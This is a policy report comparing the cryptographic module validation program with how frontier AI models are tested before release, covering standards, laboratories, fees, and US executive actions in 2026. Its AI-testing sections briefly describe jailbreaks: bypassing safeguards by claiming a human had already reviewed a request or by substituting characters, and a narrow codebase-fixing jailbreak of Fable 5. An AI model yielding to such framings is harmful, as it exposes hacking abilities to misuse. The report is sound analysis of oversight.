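# The Cryptographic Module Validation Program as a Model for Certifying AI Systems Before Deployment

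## What the cryptographic program is, and how AI systems are tested before release now

A US federal agency that wants to buy encryption software can check a public online list for a numbered certificate covering the exact version on offer. Before a version is certified, a private laboratory tests it against a published government standard, and two governments review the laboratory's report. The list is part of the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run jointly. An agency that wants to buy access to an AI model has no comparable list to check, because no US body certifies versions of AI models. There is also no public federal standard that specifies what tests a model must pass before its developer releases it.

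People who want to close that gap disagree about how. Some propose a government certificate modeled on the cryptographic program, some propose licensed private verifiers, and others would rely on insurance and on testing by the government itself. The CMVP has certified products for three decades, so it is one of the few sources of evidence on how such a scheme works in practice.

### What a certificate covers

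A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware, inside a defined boundary, that performs encryption and related functions such as generating keys. It is usually one part of a larger product, and the certificate covers only that part. Certificate 5581 in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a set of web pages that NIST keeps current, is an ordinary example. It covers the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library that supplies encryption to programs written in Go. The entry gives the standard (FIPS 140-3), the security level (1, the lowest of four), the status (active) and an expiry date of November 12, 2031. It also lists the module's approved algorithms, with references to a separate test of them. According to the entry, the certificate holds only while the module runs in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come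 from outside the module.

A standard, in this setting, is a document whose requirements are precise enough for a laboratory to check. FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standard) 140-3 adopts an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its requirements fall into 11 areas of design and implementation. The laboratories are private companies, but each must be accredited, meaning that an official body has found it competent to test against this standard. A vendor takes its module to one of these laboratories, which sends its report to the CMVP. The CMVP then decides whether to issue a certificate, a decision the program calls validation.

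The certificate shows that the module meets the written requirements. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns buyers that the standard has no requirements on a module's supply chain or on the vendor's reliability, reputation or ownership, so validation does not assess them. In the same guidance, the Centre also tells buyers that a validated product "ensures the vendor implemented the product correctly". The certificate cannot guarantee this, because a module can meet every requirement and still have a flaw that the requirements do not address.

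The Canadian guidance goes through eight phrases that vendors use in their marketing and accepts only one, the statement that the module has been validated and has a certificate number. It rejects "designed for compliance" and the claim that outsiders have independently reviewed and tested the module.

The program gets its force from a purchasing rule. Federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they require encryption, and NIST treats data protected by unvalidated encryption as unencrypted. If the program revokes a module's validation, agencies may no longer use the module. A company can still sell unvalidated encryption to private customers, but it gives up the government market for that product.

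### From 1995 to FIPS 140-3

The two governments started the program in 1995 to test modules against FIPS 140-1, which the US government had issued the year before. FIPS 140-2 replaced that standard in 2001, and FIPS 140-3 followed in 2019. The transition to FIPS 140-3 has been slow. The CMVP began validating modules to the new standard in September 2020 but accepted FIPS 140-2 submissions until the end of March 2022. A backlog built up, and in June 2024 the program began issuing interim validations to modules that had been waiting since before January of that year. An interim validation lasts two years instead of the five years of a full validation.

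NIST set September 21, 2026 as the last day for agencies to put FIPS 140-2 modules into new systems. After that date, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates move to a "historical" list, and agencies may keep those modules only in systems that already have them.

The CMVP has validated over 5,000 modules, of which over 1,000 are active, according to the program page that NIST last reviewed on November 20, 2026. The page listed the same round figures in April, before the September cutoff, so the active count may not yet reflect the cutoff. Either way, most of the certificates the program has issued are no longer active.

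### What a "version" of an AI model is

An AI model's behavior comes mainly from its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Engineers write the training program but not the weights, and they cannot point to lines of code that make a model refuse one request and answer another. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes the weights and can change the behavior, sometimes in ways the people doing it did not intend.

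Developers also add safeguards to a model, such as filters that block certain requests, and can offer the same weights to customers under different names with different safeguards. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is the underlying model and has strong hacking abilities. Fable 5 is built on it and adds protections meant to prevent users from accessing those abilities. A certificate for "the exact version" of Fable 5 would have to specify both the weights and the protections.

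### How US developers and agencies check models now

The debate over certification is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Four arrangements relate to their release in the United States: testing agreements between developers and a Commerce Department center, an executive order, the government's use of export controls, and an accord between the White House and six companies. The table compares them with the CMVP.

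| Arrangement | Public standard | Accredited outside tester | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMVP, for encryption | Yes, FIPS 140-3 | Yes | Yes, numbered and public |
| Commerce Department testing agreements | No | No, the center does the testing | No |
| Executive order, June 2026 | No, the benchmark is classified | No, federal agencies assess | No |
| Export-control action, June 2026 | No | No | No |
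| White House accord, September 2026 | No, companies set internal standards | An external auditor, with no accreditation | No |

The testing agreements are the most established of the four. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it access to unreleased models, in addition to its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 assessments by then. Developers sometimes provide a version with reduced safeguards so that the center can assess the model's underlying capabilities.

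In earlier testing with Anthropic, the center found that a user could get past a model's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text, and Anthropic then patched both weaknesses. Such a test gives the developer a set of findings, but there is no published pass mark and no certificate for customers to consult. The center also lacks permanent legal standing, and one director lasted four days before White House officials forced him out over his ties to Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, from unnamed sources, that in June officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put its new executive order into effect.

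President Trump had signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process that measures the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) making that determination. By the same deadline, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered and can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. This access comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", the organizations that get it early, so it may end well before the public release. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

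Unlike a certificate, which a cryptographic module earns by meeting requirements, the "covered" designation means that a model is capable enough to cause concern. The order creates no later step at which the government declares the model fit for release. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model over the threshold.

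The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside party equipped to catch errors. The objection is a good one, though NIST also writes the cryptographic standard and helps decide which modules meet it. The CMVP differs in having separate laboratories that do the testing and a standard that anyone can read.

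Nobody outside the process can read the AI framework. On August 3 the White House said it had met its deadline but, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. A day later, three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and remained so in mid-October. There is a reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret, because developers could train their models on the questions. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on which models the framework covers and who qualifies as a trusted partner.

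### The June withdrawal

Ten days after the order, the government showed it could also act outside any testing framework. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Given that scope, the company said it had no choice but to switch both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

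The reason appears to have been a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as narrow. According to the statement, it consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic also says that before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared, and Anthropic said the letter itself gave no specifics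 of the security concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous to release.

The episode is the clearest case so far of what lacking a certificate means in practice. Anthropic had put its model through extensive outside testing, some of it by the same government that then stopped the release, but had no official finding to show for it. Its position resembled that of an encryption vendor whose product has been "independently reviewed and tested", one of the phrases the Canadian guidance rejects. A public standard would at least have given the two sides a definite question to argue about, whether a narrow jailbreak counts as a failure to conform. It might not have kept Fable 5 on the market, since a certificate does not override export-control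 law. Anthropic itself asked for a statutory process through which the government could block unsafe deployments.

Commerce withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated June 30, after what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counted as an 18-day standoff. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). After the ban and this request, few critics accept the word "voluntary". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the August framework voluntary in name only, as does Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That label fairly describes the government's leverage, but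 an ordinary licensing system, unlike this framework, would have criteria that applicants could read.

### The September accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI) dates from September 29. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later official statements list under SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the two-page text asks of each company:

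- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

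It had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce how they will put the technical controls in place. "Minimum internal standards" for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

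Of the four arrangements, the accord comes nearest to the cryptographic model because it provides for a tester from outside both the company and the government. Each company hires its own auditor, as an encryption vendor hires its own laboratory, but no official body has to find the auditor competent first, and no agency reviews the report afterwards. The auditor judges whether a company's controls work, rather than testing a particular model. The deadlines are also in an odd order, with the auditors due a month before the standards. Stan (2026) pointed out on December 6, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

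## How a cryptographic module is tested and certified

In the CMVP, the standard comes before the testers, unlike in the White House accord. A laboratory works through a numbered list of 567 test requirements, according to *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory sets aside those that do not apply to the product and records how the product meets each of the others. For a plain software library, 317 requirements apply.

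Suppose a company has written such a library, which encrypts files and network traffic for other programs, and wants federal agencies to buy it. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), the work falls to these parties:

| Party | Task |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Designs the module, sets its boundary, writes the documentation, picks and hires the laboratory |
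| Accredited laboratory | Tests the module and reports the results |
| National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), a part of NIST | Decides whether a laboratory is competent to test |
| NIST | Reviews the report, issues the certificate with the Canadian Centre, charges a fee for the review |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Reviews the report and issues the certificate with NIST, charges nothing |
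| Buyer | Checks that the version on offer is the version on the certificate |

### The laboratory

The vendor may hire any accredited laboratory. It gives the laboratory its documentation, then either delivers the library or prepares it for testing at the vendor's own site.

A new laboratory has one year to complete the accreditation process. NVLAP sends a team that normally includes at least one technical assessor from the CMVP. The team reviews the laboratory's management system and spends two or three days on site. At least two of the laboratory's testers must pass an exam of about 100 questions, and the laboratory must test a sample module so that the CMVP can judge its report. NVLAP decides after hearing the CMVP's recommendation, so the CMVP has a say in whether the laboratories whose reports it reviews keep their accreditation. Testers retake the exam every four years. After its first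 year, a laboratory must submit at least two reports annually, or NVLAP may suspend it.

A laboratory may not test a module if it has a financial interest in the module, designed or coded any part of it, or wrote its original documentation. The laboratory may, however, compile some of the required documents, including the public description of the module, from the vendor's existing material, and then check them itself. It must show where each piece came from in the vendor's papers, which limits the risk of checking its own work, but a tester is probably less likely to notice a gap in a description that a colleague wrote.

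### Drawing the boundary

The vendor defines the module's boundary. For a software library, the boundary usually encloses the compiled files that do the encryption. The application that calls the library, the operating system, and the processor are outside it.

A narrow boundary is attractive because it leaves less to test and fewer later changes will affect the certified part, but the certificate also covers less. The laboratory cannot move the boundary, but it checks what is inside. For example, the tester must confirm that the module contains a source listing for each component on the vendor's list.

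Many libraries include older or unapproved algorithms for customers outside government, so the vendor must also define an approved mode. Every service in the module must signal when it is using an approved algorithm in an approved way. A program that calls the library can then check whether the certificate covers the encryption it is getting.

### Choosing a security level

The standard has four levels because modules protect different kinds of data in different places. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes data ranging from low-value administrative data to data that protects lives, and locations ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected site. The vendor chooses which level to claim, usually with particular buyers in mind.

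| Level | Operators | Physical protection | Requirements, software | Requirements, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate roles, no login needed | Production-grade parts | 317 | 340 |
| 2 | Must prove a role or an identity | Opaque casing that shows tampering | 391 | 427 |
| 3 | Must prove an individual identity | Strong casing that detects an opened cover and responds | Not available | 455 |
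| 4 | Must use more than one proof of identity | Full envelope that detects tampering, and defenses against induced faults | Not available | 475 |

A software-only module can reach only security levels 1 and 2. Celi and colleagues count 82 requirements on physical security, and none of them apply to a software library, because it has no casing.

Level 2 adds 74 requirements to level 1. Of these, 40 concern the operating environment, mainly the operating system's access controls and audit logs, and another 18 concern roles and authentication. The requirements on self-tests, interfaces and module specification are the same at both levels. A level 2 software library therefore runs on a better-controlled computer and has more checks on who is using it, but its encryption need not be any stronger than a level 1 library's. The vendor in this example chooses level 1, the level of the Go module's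 certificate.

### Testing the algorithms

Before the laboratory can finish testing the module, each approved algorithm in it must go through a separate program, the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP). The CAVP tests each one by comparing its output with known answers.

The most widely used encryption algorithm, AES, shows how this works. AES takes a secret key and a block of 128 bits and turns the block into another 128 bits. The federal standard that defines it, FIPS 197, includes this worked example, in which each digit or letter stands for four bits:

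```
Key:             000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f
Input:           00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff
Correct output:  69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a
```

The tester feeds the key and the input to the library, which passes only if its output matches the third line in every digit. There are 2^128 possible outputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, so a faulty implementation has practically no chance of producing the right one by luck. The tester does not have to understand the vendor's code or exercise any judgment, and two laboratories that run the same test will reach the same verdict. Very little that people want to know about an AI model can be checked against a known correct answer in this way.

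The laboratory runs many tests, because one correct answer proves little. A NIST server sends test inputs to the laboratory, which runs them through the vendor's implementation and returns the outputs. The server then compares these with the correct outputs. Some AES tests run a long chain of encryptions, using each output as the next input, so a single error early in the chain makes the final value wrong.

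The preferred way to run these tests is through the interfaces the finished module offers its users. If those interfaces do not give access to the algorithm, the vendor may modify the module under the laboratory's supervision, or the laboratory may use a simulator. Both alternatives are less desirable because the tested code differs slightly from the code customers will run.

Tests against known answers sample a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can miss an error that appears only on rare ones. The server also cannot check some requirements in the algorithm standards, and NIST makes the laboratory responsible for showing that the module meets those too. Some algorithms, including many digital signatures, use a fresh random number each time and so have many correct outputs for the same input. A tester can fix the random number in advance or, for a signature, verify it with the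 matching public key.

### Testing the source of randomness

Keys have to be unpredictable, so the module needs a source of random numbers, called an entropy source. A known-answer test cannot check an entropy source, because the source's output should not be predictable. NIST validates entropy sources through a separate process.

The quantity to establish is the min-entropy, which measures how hard the output is to guess. If the likeliest output has probability *p*, then the min-entropy is

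H = −log₂ *p* bits.

Suppose a source produces one byte at a time, with 256 possible values. If all values are equally likely, *p* is 1/256 and each byte carries 8 bits of min-entropy. If the most likely value turns up one time in 16, each byte carries only 4 bits. A library that needs 256 bits of min-entropy for a key must then collect 64 bytes from this source, instead of the 32 it would need from a perfect one.

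To estimate *H*, the tester collects a run of at least a million outputs, as NIST's Special Publication 800-90B requires, and applies a set of statistical estimators. Statistics alone are not enough, because an ordinary deterministic generator also produces output that looks random, even though anyone who knows its starting value can predict all of it. The submission therefore includes a written analysis of why the source should be unpredictable. A reviewer has to find that analysis convincing, which makes entropy testing less clear-cut than algorithm testing. Entropy testing is also the part of the program that most resembles AI evaluation, where testers combine measurements with an argument about how the system works.

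The source must also keep testing itself while it runs, and one test counts repeated bytes. If a source has 4 bits of min-entropy per byte, the chance that the next five bytes all match the current one is at most (1/16)^5, or about one in a million. Such a source can therefore raise an alarm whenever it produces the same byte six times in a row, with few false alarms.

A software library often takes its randomness from the operating system. In July 2024 NIST changed its guidance so that a source of randomness in the module's operating environment needs its own validation, even when the module only passively receives its output. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2025), a running log of official interpretations of the standard, records this change and many others.

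### Working through the list

ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard behind FIPS 140-3, sets the requirements for a module. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, quotes each requirement as an assertion, then lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take to check it. NIST can add, change or delete these steps for the CMVP in its own publications. Anyone can buy the two ISO standards, but NIST gives away only a limited number of copies.

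In a simple example from the area of software security, an assertion requires the vendor to provide the documents named in an annex. The vendor submits those documents as evidence, and the tester verifies that they are complete.

Quite a lot of the list is of this kind. Celi and colleagues tag each of the 567 requirements according to the evidence that it calls for. Adding up their tags gives these totals:

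| Evidence needed | Requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documents or source code only | 285 | 50% |
| Functional test only | 196 | 35% |
| Both, or either one | 86 | 15% |

In a functional test, the tester operates the module and watches what it does. The tag "documents" includes design papers, user guides and the public security policy. The mix of methods varies by subject. For life-cycle assurance, which covers how the vendor develops and delivers the module, the tester can check 44 of 52 requirements from documents or code alone. For roles and authentication, 35 of 74 requirements need only a functional test.

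Four real requirements give an idea of the range:

- **TE11.08.01, all levels, documents.** The tester verifies that the vendor has described every state the module can be in, and what causes it to move from one state to another.
- **TE09.03.02, all levels, functional test.** For each key or other sensitive value that a user can enter, the tester first enters it in the correct role. The tester then tries again in the wrong role and verifies that the module does not allow it.
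- **TE03.21.01, levels 3 and 4, functional test.** The tester operates the module and verifies that it shows when its trusted channel, a protected path for sensitive data, is in use.
- **TE04.59.01, level 4, documents and functional test.** The tester follows the vendor's documentation to log in with multi-factor authentication.

Only the first two apply to the vendor's level 1 library. The second shows directly that the module refuses a user it should refuse. The first shows that a description exists and is complete, but the module could still behave differently. Celi and colleagues answer that later functional tests and code reviews check whether such descriptions are accurate. That is true of many descriptions, but it means that the 285 document and code requirements depend on the others. The totals also don't measure effort, since one requirement may take a minute and another several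 days.

Source code review provides stronger evidence than reading the manual. For example, if a module checks the format of incoming data, the tester must examine the source code to confirm that the component named in the documentation performs the check. An AI model's weights contain no equivalent code for a reviewer to read.

For functional tests, the tester may work in the laboratory, connect remotely, or watch the vendor's staff operate the module in a controlled setting. NIST does not allow an emulator or simulator for tests of the module's normal operation, so these tests must use the actual module.

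When the library fails a requirement, the laboratory tells the vendor, which corrects the library or its documents and sends them back. This can happen many times. The laboratory may submit the module to the CMVP only after finding that it meets every applicable requirement, and faces penalties for submitting one that does not.

The standard is detailed but does not cover every case, so a laboratory that is unsure how a requirement applies can ask the CMVP. The CMVP's answers are not binding until it has seen the full report. NIST publishes interpretations of general relevance in its FIPS 140-3 guidance. It lists 22 rounds of changes to that guidance between the first release in September 2020 and September 2025, though some only corrected numbering.

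### The tests a module runs on itself

The laboratory examines the library for a few weeks or months, and customers then use it for years, so the standard requires a module to test itself. For a level 1 library, 68 of the 317 requirements concern self-tests, more than any other subject.

Some self-tests run before the library offers any service. The main one checks the library's code for tampering and accidental corruption. The library computes a short value from its own files and compares it with one the vendor stored at build time. At level 1 the vendor may use any approved technique for this check. Level 2 requires a digital signature or an authentication code computed with a secret key, and levels 3 and 4 require a signature. The difference matters if an attacker can replace files, because someone who alters the library can also recompute a plain checksum but cannot forge the vendor's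 signature without the vendor's private key.

Other self-tests run when a particular event calls for them:

- Before the library first uses an algorithm, it runs a small known-answer test, with a key, an input and the correct output stored inside it.
- When it creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, it checks that they belong together, for instance by signing something with the private key and verifying the signature with the public one.
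- When it loads new code, it verifies where the code came from.
- When a person types in a key by hand, it checks for typing errors.

If a test fails, the module enters an error state and must stop sending out data. The laboratory also verifies this, by deliberately making tests fail. It may use a modified version of the module to cause the error, but it may not change the code that responds to it. If the laboratory cannot force the real module into the error state, it may use an emulator or simulator, provided it explains why.

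These tests are good at catching damage, such as a corrupted file or a failing chip. They are much worse at catching design mistakes, because the vendor writes both the code and the test from the same understanding of the algorithm. They also need frequent upkeep. NIST changed its guidance on algorithm self-tests in ten of the 22 rounds. In August 2024 it added tests for algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, which are specified in three federal standards (FIPS 203, 204 and 205). In April 2025 it changed one of the related notes from a requirement to a recommendation, because it was hard to test every way those algorithms can reject an input.

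### The report and the government review

The laboratory enters its findings in a NIST reporting tool. It must address each test requirement separately and may not just refer to its answer to another. The package also includes the security policy, a public document that describes what the module does, which roles and services it has, and how to put it into its approved mode. In one functional test, the laboratory follows those instructions to see whether they work.

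Review does not begin until the laboratory has paid NIST. The fees that NIST (2026) publishes for a new module depend on the security level:

| Submission | Fee | Extra fee for a complex or poor submission |
|---|---|---|
| Module, level 1 | $16,000 | $3,000 |
| Module, level 2 | $17,000 | $4,000 |
| Module, level 3 | $17,500 | $4,000 |
| Module, level 4 | $19,000 | $4,000 |
| Entropy source | $5,500 | $1,500 |

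The NIST fees total $21,500 if the vendor's library is at level 1 and includes its own new entropy source. The level 1 fee has doubled since October 2021, when it was $8,000. The laboratory charges the vendor separately for testing. That price is private, and NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) refers vendors to the laboratories.

Once a reviewer is free, NIST and the Canadian Centre examine the package and send the laboratory their comments. Most are technical questions about whether the module meets a requirement or the report is accurate and complete. The laboratory consults the vendor, answers the comments and resubmits the whole package. This repeats until the reviewers have no more comments. The public can get some idea of whether the program, the laboratory or the vendor must act next from NIST's *Modules In Process List*, although vendors can keep their names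 off it.

The reviewers work from the laboratory's evidence and do not repeat its tests. For the many requirements where that evidence is a confidential design document, the CMVP needs only the laboratory's assurance that it has done the check, according to Celi and colleagues. Government reviewers can catch an incomplete or contradictory report, but they are less likely to notice when a laboratory looked at the right document and missed a problem, so the certificate depends heavily on the testers' competence.

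If the laboratory does not answer comments within 90 days, the CMVP puts the module on hold, and after 180 days it normally drops the module. It may also drop a module that has not finished within two years of the start of review. The vendor of a dropped module has to start again and pay a new fee. None of these limits covers the time a module spends waiting for a reviewer.

Both governments have to agree to validate a module, except in rare cases where the law prevents one country from sharing details of the product with the other. In those cases, the government that can't share the details does the review alone. The governments assign each validated module a certificate number, publish its entry in the online database with a link to its security policy, and sign a combined certificate each month for all the modules validated that month.

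### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to specific versions of the module. The entry gives the version number and the configuration that the laboratory used, including the operating environments. These are the combinations of operating system and processor on which the laboratory ran the tests. If it tested version 1.2.0 of the library on one release of Linux and one type of processor, the governments have validated only that version in that environment. Version 1.2.1 counts as a different product, even if the vendor changed only a few lines to fix a bug. NIST states that any change outside the validation or re-validation process invalidates the module.

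A vendor can have more operating environments added to the entry on its own affirmation, without a laboratory test. NIST doesn't charge for this. A buyer who wants tested assurance should therefore check which environments the laboratory tested and which the vendor only affirmed.

A certificate also lasts only five years, after which the module moves automatically to the historical list, as the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) explains in *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026). An agency that already uses a historical module must decide for itself whether to accept the risk of keeping it.

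Testing and certification do not cover much of what determines whether data is safe. The certificate would still be accurate if the program that calls the library encrypted a file correctly and then wrote the key to an unprotected log, or if an administrator left the library in its unapproved mode.

Validation also does not cover some attacks on the module itself. An attacker can sometimes work out a key without opening a device or breaking the algorithm, by measuring how much power the device draws or how long an operation takes. FIPS 140-3 has an area for these non-invasive attacks, which contains three of the library's 317 requirements, but the CMVP does not yet enforce them. NIST issued a draft revision of the test measures for such attacks in August 2021 and still listed it as a draft in November 2025. For any other attack that has no testable requirement, the standard only requires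 the vendor to specify what defenses it claims.

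## The case for a government certificate based on accredited laboratories

No prominent proposal for certifying AI systems names the CMVP or FIPS 140 as its template. The closest is *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021), which reviews FIPS 140-3 among other security schemes that might help people decide how far to trust a robot. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (2023) proposes public AI offices that would keep a register of assessed systems and could issue certificates, but they could also accept a company's self-assessment. The case for copying the cryptographic program must therefore rest on how that program works and on the arguments and experience behind similar schemes, especially the EU's.

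### What the program's form would add

The basic argument for certification is that a developer knows far more about its model than a buyer does. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, point out that a buyer can learn some things, such as whether a model is biased, only by observing it many times, and others, such as how thoroughly the developer tested it, only with inside information. A certifier can collect both kinds of evidence once for every buyer.

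They also cite studies of ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management. Companies that held it were more likely to follow the practices it describes, and companies that followed those practices had better environmental records. These results are encouraging, though the reason may be that well-run companies are more likely to apply.

Each part of the CMVP would fill a gap in how the US government now checks AI models. With a public standard, developers would know the requirements before they finish a model, and outsiders could criticize any that are too weak. Private laboratories would add capacity because new ones can open wherever developers will pay for testing, while CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, can grow only as fast as its budget. The government would rule on every laboratory report, which would hold the laboratories to one interpretation of the standard.

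Buyers can check the public list of validated modules, and anyone with specific technical evidence that a listed module does not conform can send it to the CMVP. According to NIST, the program removes sensitive details and forwards the evidence to the laboratory that tested the module. If the laboratory and the program confirm the problem, the program can remove the module from the active list, and it also investigates the laboratory's testing. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in an AI model can tell the developer or the press, but there is no official finding to contest.

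Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessors be independent, gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and reassess what they have certified. The CMVP does well on independence but less well on the other two, since half of its test requirements call only for documents or source code and a certificate lasts five years. An AI scheme could adopt the program's structure without those features.

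### The purchasing lever

The CMVP needs no general licensing law because its purchasing rule binds federal agencies, not vendors. According to an archived NIST page, the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 left no statutory provision for waiving the standard, so agencies cannot easily avoid the rule. Vendors that want federal customers therefore pay for testing voluntarily.

The demand also reaches companies that never sell to the government. A company can build another company's validated module into its own product and advertise "FIPS 140-3 Inside", although it cannot call the whole product validated. The module's maker therefore gains customers from its certificate even if none of them is an agency. Corsec's *Deconstructing FIPS 140-3* reports that commercial customers and regulated industries now ask for validation too. Corsec is a consultancy that helps vendors get validated,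 so it has an interest in this claim, but the claim is plausible because maintaining one version of a product for all customers is usually cheaper than maintaining two.

The rule is less strict for cloud services. FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal use, issued a simplified policy, *Using Cryptographic Modules*, in November 2025. Providers must document the modules that protect federal data and record whether each is validated or is an "update stream" of a validated one, but the policy only recommends using validated modules.

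A purchasing rule has a clear advantage over licensing for AI. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, part of a Commerce Department report on AI accountability, cites the security firm Trail of Bits's objection that a general AI license would impede the use of ordinary software, because common definitions of AI do not distinguish it from other software. An agency that buys a particular model avoids this problem because it knows what it is buying and can put the requirement in the contract. Congress also does not have to decide who may release a model to the public.

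Requiring agencies to buy only certified products wouldn't affect models that developers use only internally, or models whose weights a foreign company gives away. A developer could also sell agencies a certified version and everyone else a different one. The rule works only if agencies are willing to go without uncertified products. An agency that turns down one encryption module can choose from over a thousand others with active certificates, but only a few companies make frontier models. If the best model had no certificate, the pressure to grant an exception would be strong.

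### What a similar rule for AI would need

If Congress told agencies to buy only validated AI models, the rule would first have to define the product. An AI model's boundary would probably have to include the standing instructions and tools the developer gives the model, as well as the weights and safeguards, because all of these affect what it does. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation* acknowledges that models and datasets are often difficult to break into units that testers can easily evaluate. An AI developer may be unable to draw as narrow a boundary as an encryption vendor can.

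The rule would also need a standard. NIST took comments on that outline until September 2025 for its first public draft. According to NIST (2025), the agency plans to submit the finished text to a private standards organization, which could develop it into a voluntary standard. A voluntary standard can still become a purchasing requirement, as the international standard behind FIPS 140-3 did. Keeping pace with AI is the harder problem. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that NIST's Victoria Pillitteri acknowledged that AI moves too fast for the agency's standards to keep up.

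Accredited testers for AI are further off. The *VET AI Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, defines "external artificial intelligence assurance" as an independent and impartial evaluation of an AI system. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have NIST work with agencies and industry on guidelines for third-party evaluators. Guidelines would help evaluators work in similar ways, but someone would still have to decide which evaluators are competent.

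Finally, the rule would have to list what agencies may not do with an uncertified model, such as letting it change records without a person's approval. An agency with an unvalidated encryption module can treat the data as unencrypted, but an AI model has no such fallback.

### The Pentagon's attempt

The nearest US purchasing rule for AI is in the defense policy law that Congress enacted in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department buys and then require contractors to follow it. The framework covers the weights, source code, training data and evaluation software, and must address theft, tampering, poisoned data and insider threats. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must also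 weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

The section covers the security of AI systems and contains no test of whether a model behaves well. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, a separate provision of the same law calls for a framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027, that covers performance and testing as well as security.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's security rules could become the standard for the wider market because the Pentagon buys so much. It also notes that Section 1513 sets no implementation deadline and requires only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026.

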